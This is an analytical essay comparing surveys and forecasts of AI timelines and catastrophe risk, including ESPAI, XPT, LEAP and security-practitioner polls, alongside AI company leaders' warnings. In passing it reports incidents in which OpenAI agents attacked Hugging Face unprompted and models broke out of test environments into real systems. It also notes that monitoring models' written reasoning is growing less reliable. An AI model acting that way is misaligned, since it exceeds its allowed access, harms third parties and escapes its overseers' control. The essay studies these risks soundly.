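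The 2028 target is more demanding because an automated researcher would have to choose its own questions. OpenAI sorts research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Between January and August, agents did more in all six, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output. The recent gains are therefore weak evidence of progress in the ability that separates a researcher from an intern. OpenAI also expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because of bottlenecks like those LEAP's panelists described.

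### Warnings from leaders and staff

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on the day of its release (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later had 1,171. Those who signed include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and warned that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems.

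The letter's signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technical methods and rules that would make it possible to pace AI development. This request was narrower than the call to slow down described in news reports such as ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Someone who wanted development to continue at full speed for now, but wanted a way to slow it later, could have signed the letter.

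The letter contains no dates or probabilities. Readers also can't tell from it what share of AI company staff agree, because there is no count of those who read it and declined to sign.

Amodei went further in September. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The essay came days after an Anthropic employee resigned over safety, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026).

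Amodei feared that 6 to 12 months later, between March and September 2027, a swarm like this might be able to take over the whole internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He could be right even if no such attack happens, because he forecast what a swarm would be able to do, and because his warning might lead companies to prevent an attack. Outside testers could settle whether he was right by measuring what the agents can do in a sealed copy of a network.

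A week earlier, Pachocki (2026) had given a similar warning in *An Alien Mind*, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards. One of OpenAI's main ways of checking for it is to read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and Pachocki reported that this was becoming less reliable. But he also thought the need for defences against other people's AI was a strong argument for training smarter models quickly. Kahn called this argument circular. Pachocki proposed slowing down where safety requires it while using AI to speed up safety research.

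Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. On 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include a 60-to-90-day wait before a company could use a new model to help develop the next one. He still rejected a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable. Two days later, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day.

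### Do the warnings serve the companies?

According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own rules for its own benefit. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) described the suspicion that the companies want rules to protect their position and keep out new competitors. Audits and waiting periods cost a large company relatively little but could put a start-up out of business.

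Dave Karpf, who has spent years critiquing technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei's proposals are too weak. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. Amodei had compared the outside evaluators he wants inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied in a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. He added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

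Sacks and Karpf both accuse the companies of self-interest but propose opposite remedies. If Karpf is right, regulation should be stronger than Amodei proposed, and Sacks would presumably object to that even more than to Amodei's proposal.

Actions the companies have taken at their own expense are better evidence than what they have asked for. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a waiting period of its own, but that period is only 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't see the plan as a serious threat to profits. A company that sincerely wanted to slow down but feared losing ground to rivals that didn't would probably also choose a short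 voluntary wait.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. In August it also restricted work on Astra, its newest class of models, and published how its use of computing power changed. In the following week, the amount used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but use for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the other models were already using about three times as much as Astra, so total use fell by only about 2%.

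The belief that AI will soon be immensely powerful helps to sell shares and to justify rules that favour established companies. Both of the interests that critics identify therefore push forecasts in the same direction, so leaders' warnings are poor evidence that their timelines are free of bias. The forecasts may still be correct, since a company can benefit from a true warning.

### Inside knowledge or a habit of confidence

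Company heads may expect faster progress than surveyed experts because they see internal results that the experts do not. In mid-2023, for example, an OpenAI project produced the first results that convinced Pachocki that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, could be scaled up. OpenAI did not release such a model to the public until September 2024, so the AI researchers who answered ESPAI in October 2023 had no way of knowing about one of the most important developments of the next two years. Pachocki now says that internal results give him "a strong expectation" that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI drives its own development.

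The other explanation is selection. Someone who thought in 2015 that AGI was a century away was unlikely to found a company to build it, and would have struggled to raise money if they had. So even if all company heads are honest, most of them are people who expected AGI early. They also have an incentive to predict early success, because a company head who tells recruits and investors that it is decades away will probably lose them to a more confident rival.

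Inside knowledge can't easily account for the whole gap. Companies usually see a new model months before the public does, or perhaps a year or more before for reasoning models. But dates between 2026 and 2029 are about two decades earlier than 2047, the date the 2023 ESPAI gave for HLMI. A short head start could explain that difference only if the unreleased results were decisive, for example by showing that AI can already improve itself with little help. Hassabis and Amodei both see frontier systems before release, yet their forecasts for human-level AI are at least several years apart. People inside the companies are often surprised too. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who signed the July letter, wrote that the recent pace had shocked him even after three years of evaluating what AI can do.

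Selection doesn't explain everything either. Todd's comparison found that most forecasters had expected too little progress, whereas events should have moved towards the experts' forecasts if leaders were simply overconfident. OpenAI has also published results that a company interested only in hype would have left out, such as the 25% success rate on code that serves models.

Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the explanations:

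| Evidence | If leaders know more | If they are selected or rewarded for confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts about their own next models | Usually accurate | Usually too early |
| Forecasts about unemployment or robots | No better than other people's | Too early as well |
| Outside experts' forecasts after seeing unreleased systems | Move most of the way towards the leaders' | Barely move |
| Forecasts by staff who leave and sell their shares | Change slowly, as their knowledge goes out of date | Become later soon after they leave, if rewards were the cause |

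There is still little evidence on the forecasts in the first two rows. Musk was too early about AI in general and Amodei about code, while OpenAI says it met its intern target. These are only a few forecasts, chosen because people remember them, and some are worded so vaguely that they are hard to score.

The third row describes an experiment that a company could run now. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. It could ask a larger group of independent forecasters for dated probabilities, show a random half of them its unreleased models and research plans, then ask everyone again. The difference between the two halves would measure the value of the inside information. The company could protect its secrets by keeping the forecasts sealed until the models were public.

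## Probabilities of catastrophe and large-scale harm

In an open letter signed in July 2026, AI company staff warned that AI could outgrow people's ability to control it, but they gave no probabilities. Other experts have given thousands of probability estimates, ranging from zero to near certainty. Some of that range reflects real disagreement, and the rest arises because the questions cover different events and deadlines, and sometimes include an assumption that news reports leave out.

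### Six figures from one survey

Nearly everyone who took the 2023 ESPAI answered two questions about something like human extinction. In one, they assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also got one of three more direct questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". These are the results from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) and from Grace and colleagues:

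| Event | Deadline | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI exists | None | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

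Any of six numbers in this table could be reported as the risk according to AI researchers. Two of them, 5% and 14.4%, are the median and mean of the same 655 people's answers to one question. Half of these people answered 5% or less, adding at most 2.5 points to the mean, so the other half must have averaged at least (14.4 − 2.5) ÷ 0.5, or about 24%.

The differences between the rows are harder to justify. Extinction caused by loss of control is one kind of extinction from AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, yet respondents rated it higher on every measure. Since AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, the wording is almost certainly responsible. Perhaps naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. The low mean in the first row is also odd, because assuming that HLMI will exist should, if anything, raise the estimate. Respondents who feared disempowerment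 may have counted it as "on balance bad", which received 18% on average.

"Extinction risk" is also an imprecise label for any of these figures. In its FAQ, AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the probability refers to literal extinction, and that some respondents wrote about other disasters when given the chance.

In the 2023 ESPAI, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The mean probabilities of a bad and an extremely bad outcome add up to 27%. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey, who also assumed that HLMI would exist, put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three.

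The median probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three published rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, while the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier. Researchers came to expect HLMI sooner without rating an extremely bad outcome as more likely, so short timelines and high risk are separate beliefs, even if many people hold both.

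AI Impacts found that the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to respond, but that doesn't explain the overall median of 5%.

The survey also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, defined as work aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than improving what AI can do. In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted it to have more priority than it had, up from 49% in 2016. The examples of safety research included finding biases in AI models, so those who wanted more of it did not necessarily fear extinction. Respondents were much more divided on a problem described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a very capable AI may carry out a request to the letter and still produce something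 nobody wanted. More than half called this problem at least very important, but only 31% thought it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI, and 30% thought it less valuable. In addition, 55% said that misunderstanding explained people's concerns about AI to a large extent or almost entirely.

### Four months of argument

ESPAI respondents never had to defend an answer. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters spent four months doing so. The experts included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, as well as people who study existential risk in general. The tournament had four stages:

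1. Participants made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons.
2. They discussed the forecasts in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters.
3. The organisers mixed the teams, so that the two groups had to argue with each other.
4. Each team read a summary of another team's arguments, and its members could revise their forecasts a final time.

Participants could win money for accuracy and for explanations that helped other people forecast better. For deadlines after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which measured accuracy by how well participants predicted the other participants' forecasts.

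A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Neither question included a condition. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for harm caused by AI:

| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
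| Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Only 29 AI experts answered that question, so their median is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.49% to 10%). Experts and superforecasters also differed on the total risk from all causes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, compared with 9% and 1% among superforecasters. Among the individual causes, the gap in percentage points was largest for AI.

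Superforecasters and AI experts disagreed about whether advanced AI would arrive in time to do harm, but this explains only a minor part of the gap between their risk estimates. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1% and the AI experts' was 6%. Without that assumption, the same respondents' estimates had been 0.225% and 2%. Assuming AGI therefore reduced the ratio between the groups from about nine to six, and most of the remaining difference has to be explained by what they thought would happen after it arrived.

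Sceptics mostly argued that killing everyone would be very difficult. Millions of people live in remote places, and an AI would gain little from hunting them down. They said people would also fight back, with AI helping to defend them. The other side replied that an AI might need to succeed only once and could choose among many methods, including engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains. They thought it might have a motive even without malice, because people who can switch it off are an obstacle to its goals. Some sceptics doubted that anyone would put AI in charge of critical systems, while their opponents thought the efficiency gains would be too tempting to refuse.

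Few participants changed their minds over the four months. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially when no outcome could soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. The difference between near and distant forecasts would also fit a group that sincerely expects the danger to arrive late.

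Practical problems may also have kept the debate from changing more minds. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement described slow exchanges in comment threads with teammates they barely knew. One said they often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by then.

About 42% of the experts had attended an Effective Altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so some of the gap between their estimates may reflect the communities they came from rather than their expertise. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pandemics, which suggests that a general outlook on danger influences all three.

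The tournament can't yet show which group to trust. Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk, but superforecasters had an advantage because they are a small community and their higher scores came from predicting one another. Accuracy on short-range questions doesn't settle the matter either, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no link between it and views on long-run risk.

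### Looking for questions that would change minds

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a follow-up study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about that risk. The concerned group, all experts in the field, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

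They searched together for cruxes rather than trying to convert each other. A crux was a question that would resolve by 2030 and whose answer should change people's estimates of the long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute estimated that even one of the best cruxes they found would be expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

Arithmetic helps to explain why it was so little. A consistent forecaster's estimate today is the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. A sceptic at 0.12% who would move to 5% after some alarming event can therefore give that event at most a 2.4% chance (0.12 ÷ 5), because otherwise today's estimate would have to be higher. So sceptics expect anything that would alarm them not to happen, and their estimates barely change when it doesn't. A concerned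 participant who expects the danger to come after 2030 can also keep roughly the same estimate after an uneventful decade.

### Smaller disasters and faster progress

In the LEAP panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panelists estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

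Superforecasters were therefore slightly more pessimistic than experts here, although superforecasters in the XPT had been far less worried than experts about extinction. The XPT involved different people four years earlier, but the two results are compatible in any case. Many airliner crashes kill more than fifty people, and someone can expect several accidents on that scale while thinking that humanity is very hard to destroy. Panelists most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

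Both groups gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2035. For the median expert, that implies roughly a 31% chance by 2035 (half of 62%), though the product of two medians can differ from the median of the individual products.

Panelists also forecast an AI catastrophe of the size used in the XPT, with over a tenth of humanity dead within five years. This time they assumed that progress by 2030 had followed either LEAP's slow scenario, with AI as a capable assistant, or its rapid one, with AI at least as good as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for experts:

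| Deadline | If progress by 2030 is slow | If progress by 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even the 10% is below the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave without assuming rapid progress. LEAP's experts include economists and policy specialists as well as AI researchers, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried since 2022.

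It is tempting to conclude that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four fifths. But each column describes a whole world, and worlds with rapid progress may differ in other ways that matter. Suppose governments are equally likely to race each other to build AI or to cooperate. A race leads to rapid progress 90% of the time and cooperation leads to it 10% of the time, with slow progress otherwise. A race also ends in catastrophe 11% of the time and cooperation 1% of the time, whatever the speed. The risks would then be:

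- If progress is rapid: 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10%
- If progress is slow: 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%

These are the panel's figures for 2100, in an example where the speed of progress has no effect, so slowing progress without ending the race would save no lives.

The panelists probably think speed itself matters. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. But the scenarios also differ in how capable AI is in 2030, so the forecasts don't isolate the effect of speed. In the slow scenario, AI would still have 70 years to become just as capable, yet the median expert gave only a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100. The experts may think society would use the extra time well, or that slow progress until 2030 suggests AI will stay limited. A question about a specific policy, such as a two-year delay that every country observes,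 would come closer to measuring the effect of slowing down.

Forecasts of less deadly harms also varied by scenario. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert forecast for 2031 was $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Experts also gave about a 25% chance that, with rapid progress, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

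Some panelists doubted that a catastrophe could reach the 10% threshold because smaller disasters would first push governments to act. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system for safety reasons by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released them.

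### What rapid progress might bring

In the tenth survey, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, panelists made the same kind of assumptions about progress and forecast some of the benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the experts' median forecasts.

| Outcome | Recent level | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
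|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million a year | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

They also expected rapid progress to bring advanced economies 5% annual growth in 2050, up from about 2% over the past two decades. Developing economies, which grew 4.4% in 2025, would grow close to 6%. Some panelists feared that robots would let rich countries take back manufacturing, closing off the route by which poorer countries have developed. Forecasts of life satisfaction hardly changed. The world average was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and no group's median forecast went above 6.1 in any scenario.

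These benefits are hard to weigh against the risks, even in a rough calculation. If rapid progress adds eight percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, and the catastrophe kills a tenth of the world's eight billion people, the expected toll is 64 million deaths. The three diseases would kill 1.15 million fewer people a year in the rapid world, or about 58 million over 50 years if the gap stayed constant. The totals are close, but both depend heavily on the assumptions. The first would be five times larger if the catastrophe killed half of humanity, and ten extra years of life for most people would be worth far more than preventing 58 million deaths. Both totals also assume that the speed of progress causes the difference between the two imagined worlds.

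Many doubted that new AI-discovered treatments would be the main cause of the fall in deaths, because these diseases remain deadly due to poverty and weak health systems. If they are right, spending on clinics could achieve some of the benefit without faster AI.

### The view from a safety summit

Much higher estimates come from people who work on these risks. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, surveyed attendees before the event, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The median respondent gave a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question was unconditional and covered every cause, not just AI.

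The respondents also expected AGI early. They defined it as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers adopted it. Their median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, compared with 2047 for HLMI in the 2023 ESPAI. HLMI is harder to reach because it covers every task, and the ESPAI respondents answered more than two years earlier, but those differences probably don't account for most of the 14-year gap.

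Critics objected that such a summit selects for people who are worried about the risk. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible, or that AGI is a century away, has little reason to spend a career on it and is unlikely to be invited. The lowest answer anyone gave, 5%, was the median answer to most of ESPAI's questions.

Selection alone could produce a result like this. Suppose that 20% of AI researchers put the risk at 25% or more, and these researchers are 16 times as likely as the rest to work on safety. Then 80% of safety researchers would hold the high estimate, even if none of them had learned anything other researchers don't know.

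The organisers acknowledged that the group was self-selected. Some members may have become worried by studying the subject, so self-selection doesn't prove them wrong. ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave somewhat higher estimates, and they too may have been worried before they studied the subject or become worried as a result. The summit survey is useful evidence of what leading safety advocates believe, but quoting its 25% as the view of "AI experts" would mislead readers.

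The attendees disagreed about what they were forecasting. One thought extinction less than 10% likely but disempowerment much more likely. Others wouldn't count a future run by AI as disempowerment if human values still shaped it. Not all of them feared rogue AI most. Nearly three quarters wanted more effort to go into preventing people from using AI to seize power, while opinion leaned slightly towards putting less effort into preventing AI from taking over by itself. Critics pointed out that widely read memos circulated before the meeting had promoted work on preventing people from seizing power.

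### What a 5% chance of extinction means

Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked against a past record the way weather forecasts can. There are also few if any past examples of catastrophes as the XPT defined them. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* considers whether any event in recorded history would qualify. The Second World War doesn't, because it killed about 3% of the world's population.

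People usually interpret a probability of extinction as a degree of belief. Someone who says 5% should find extinction about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of 20. Readers can check whether such estimates are consistent with one another, even though they can't check them against events. For example, a person who gives 10% to extinction through loss of control of AI and 5% to extinction from AI by any route has made a mistake, because the second estimate includes the first. ESPAI's medians show this pattern across groups of respondents, which is a reason to doubt that many of them had a settled number in mind.

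Another approach is to break the event into steps. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems seeking power in unintended ways would do more than $1 trillion of damage. Each step assumes the ones before it:

- People can build AI systems that plan and act in the world, at a reasonable cost: 65%.
- They have strong incentives to do so: 80%.
- Making such systems safe is much harder than making them attractive to use: 40%.
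- Some of them seek power and do damage on that scale: 65%.

Multiplying the probabilities of these steps gives about 14%. Readers can see exactly which steps they disagree with, but the result is still imprecise. Few people could say with confidence whether the third step's probability should be 30% or 50%. Lowering every probability by ten percentage points gives about 6%, and raising every one by ten gives about 25%.

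The format of the question can matter even more. The XPT's organisers asked college graduates about extinction from AI in two ways. One group first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the ordinary way. A reduction of that size would turn a 5% estimate into about 1 in 20 million.

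AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its survey. It argues that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. Researchers are also more used to numbers than most people are. These points are reasonable, but nobody has reported the same experiment on AI researchers. It would be cheap to run, and until somebody does, it remains possible that the 5% depends heavily on asking for the answer as a percentage.

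### Using the numbers in policy

The simplest reason to use these estimates is that they show many AI researchers take extinction seriously, with a median estimate of 5% across thousands of researchers. People have often assumed that nobody who works in AI does, and AI Impacts argues that if this were true, it would be a good reason for the public to relax. The estimates correct that assumption even if 5% is a poor forecast.

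A stronger claim is that governments can put the estimates into a cost-benefit calculation. A policy is worth its cost if

p > C ÷ (r × L)

where p is the probability of the disaster, C is what the policy costs, r is the share of the risk that it removes and L is the loss if the disaster happens. Take a policy that costs $50 billion, and count only the eight billion people now alive, at $1 million each. If the policy removes a tenth of the risk, it is worthwhile when extinction is more than 0.006% likely. The XPT's superforecasters and AI experts, at 0.38% and 3%, would both approve it, so their disagreement wouldn't matter.

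If the policy removes only a thousandth of the risk, the threshold rises to about 0.6%. The experts would still approve, but the superforecasters would not. If the true probability is 1 in 20 million, neither version is close to worthwhile. The calculation is most helpful when every plausible estimate falls on the same side of the threshold.

Critics of such calculations can point out that r is as much a guess as p. Nobody has measured how much of the risk an audit law or a waiting period would remove, and a bad policy could increase it. When the possible loss L is this large, even a tiny probability can justify almost any measure, however expensive or harmful. Campaigners can also choose whichever estimate suits them. One side can quote 19.4% from ESPAI and the other 0.38% from the XPT, and few listeners will know that the ESPAI figure has no deadline and includes disempowerment, while the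 XPT figure ends in 2100 and counts only outcomes in which the population falls below 5,000.

Officials could rely more on forecasting questions that will be resolved while they are still in office. One example is LEAP's forecast of an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion, a kind of harm that governments already know how to regulate. But preventing such accidents may do little to prevent an AI takeover.

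Superforecasters and experts in the XPT disagreed about the probability of an AI catastrophe, but both gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks. The superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as one caused by AI (4% against 2.13%). Hadshar suggests that both groups saw work on AI risk as underfunded. In their answers after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear weapons first when dividing $50 billion in a world with no existing spending on such risks.

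## Risk rankings and polls of policy and security professionals

Most expert surveys include few of the officials who will have to decide what to do about AI risks. Three studies published between June and September 2026 partly fill this gap. Respondents mostly answered questions about what worried them and what governments should do, and were only sometimes asked for a forecast.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues invited 350 people to take a survey for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), finding them through professional contacts and suggestions from earlier participants. The institute offered $150 for completing the survey, and 111 people did so, answering more than 70 questions. Those with government experience had served a median of ten years. The team used a convenience sample of suitable people it could reach and did not try to represent the whole profession.

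The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, emailed a 10-to-12-minute questionnaire to its large membership and a network of partner institutes abroad. Brandt and Segal report 362 responses in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*.

The third study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), was a Delphi, a survey in several rounds in which experts see the group's answers and may revise their own. The team recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. Participants needed two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Some joined through a public form that allowed self-nomination. Where the team could count invitations, 20% of those invited took part.

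| | IST survey | CFR survey | Delphi study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 30 April to 15 July 2026 | 30 April to 16 June 2026 | September to November 2025 |
| Respondents | 111 | 362, of whom 237 finished every section | 272, of whom 214 finished all three rounds |
| Based in North America | All (in the US) | 84% | 43% |
| Work in government | 87%, now or in the past | 12% (national government) | 5% |
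| Outside support | Future of Life Institute | Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | Commonwealth Bank of Australia |

The Delphi's results concern public policy, but only about 5% of its panel (12 people) came from government. About 45% came from universities and about 4% (nine people) from frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. The CFR survey reached about 28 people working in national government, and 41% of those who gave their age were 65 or older. Only the IST survey includes many people with experience running security policy, and all of them are in one country.

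### When security practitioners expect AGI

The IST survey described AGI-like systems as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median best guess for their arrival was 2032, and 80% of respondents expected them by 2035. The median date for superintelligence, which would significantly surpass people in all domains, was 2038, though twenty respondents said it would never arrive.

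LEAP's experts, surveyed in the same spring, gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, even assuming that it arrives this century. LEAP used a stricter test for AGI, which explains part of the 18-year gap. The security practitioners' date is much closer to the 2033 given by attendees of the Summit on Existential Security. That may reflect who took part, since 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy and 85% dealt with AI risks or opportunities in their jobs.

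Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point out that the respondents' dates are also close to those of professional forecasters, and suggest that AI's progress is now obvious to different groups. But the groups may be reading the same sources. Many respondents complained that the government depends on AI companies for its understanding of AI. If the respondents' own dates came from those companies, their agreement with the forecasters adds little evidence.

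Seventeen respondents also struggled with the survey's format, which asked for the years by which AGI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. They gave years in an impossible order, such as a 10% year later than the 50% year. The analysts kept their middle estimates, so these still count towards the medians.

### Losing control, and how much risk to accept

The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. The range may be this wide partly because respondents had different ideas of what counts as operating outside human control. In July and August 2026, companies and testers disclosed several incidents in which AI models had broken out of their test environments and acted against real systems. The event has already happened if those incidents count, but not if control has to be lost permanently.

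Most respondents were evidently thinking of something less severe than a disaster. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%.

The survey then asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. About 35% of respondents would accept only a risk below 1%, 12% would accept a risk of 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name a figure. The foreword compares this decision with one in 1942, when the physicist Arthur Compton had to judge how likely the first atomic bomb was to ignite the atmosphere, and then whether to go ahead.

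Among the 56 people who gave a figure for both questions, the institute found that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. This includes 45% (about 25 people) who chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit. The other 16% chose the same range for both, so their risk estimate could have been slightly above or below their limit. The people known to think the risk exceeds their limit therefore make up less than a quarter of the full sample. The foreword's statement that "a majority of respondents" put the risk at or above their limit overstates the result.

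Speakers at the launch event overstated other results too. Mauro (2026) reports in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that Tkeshelashvili said respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33%, so the typical respondent thought this would probably not happen.

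### The sponsor and the news

The Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in AI development, both supported the project and was a partner in it. A sponsor can influence which questions the organisers think of, and people who share its concerns may be more willing to take part. The questions about extinction, loss of control and acceptable catastrophe closely match the sponsor's interests. However, the four authors were solely responsible for the analysis, and two of them work for the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP.

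When asked to balance the speed of AI development against safety, 32% of respondents leaned towards safety, 29% leaned towards speed and 38% chose "balanced". These don't look like the answers of a group of campaigners. The institute's publicity was less even-handed. It announced the results under the title *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, which echoes one respondent's prediction about the effect of domestic pressure to deregulate.

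The effect of the survey's timing is harder to assess. The survey opened soon after Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. Among the 42 people who answered the optional cybersecurity section, 52% rated AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of software flaws a critical risk, more than for any other cyber threat. The news probably made that threat more vivid, but it was also evidence of what AI could do, so an expert who became more worried was not necessarily mistaken.

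The Delphi panel also ranked weapons and cyberattacks as its top concern, and its last round ended five months before the IST survey opened, so Mythos can't be the only reason security practitioners worry about misuse. The IST survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and respondents might well give a higher chance of losing control if asked today. IST could learn something about how news affects answers by comparing responses given before 9 June, when Anthropic released a more advanced Mythos model, with those given after.

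### Military uses and red lines

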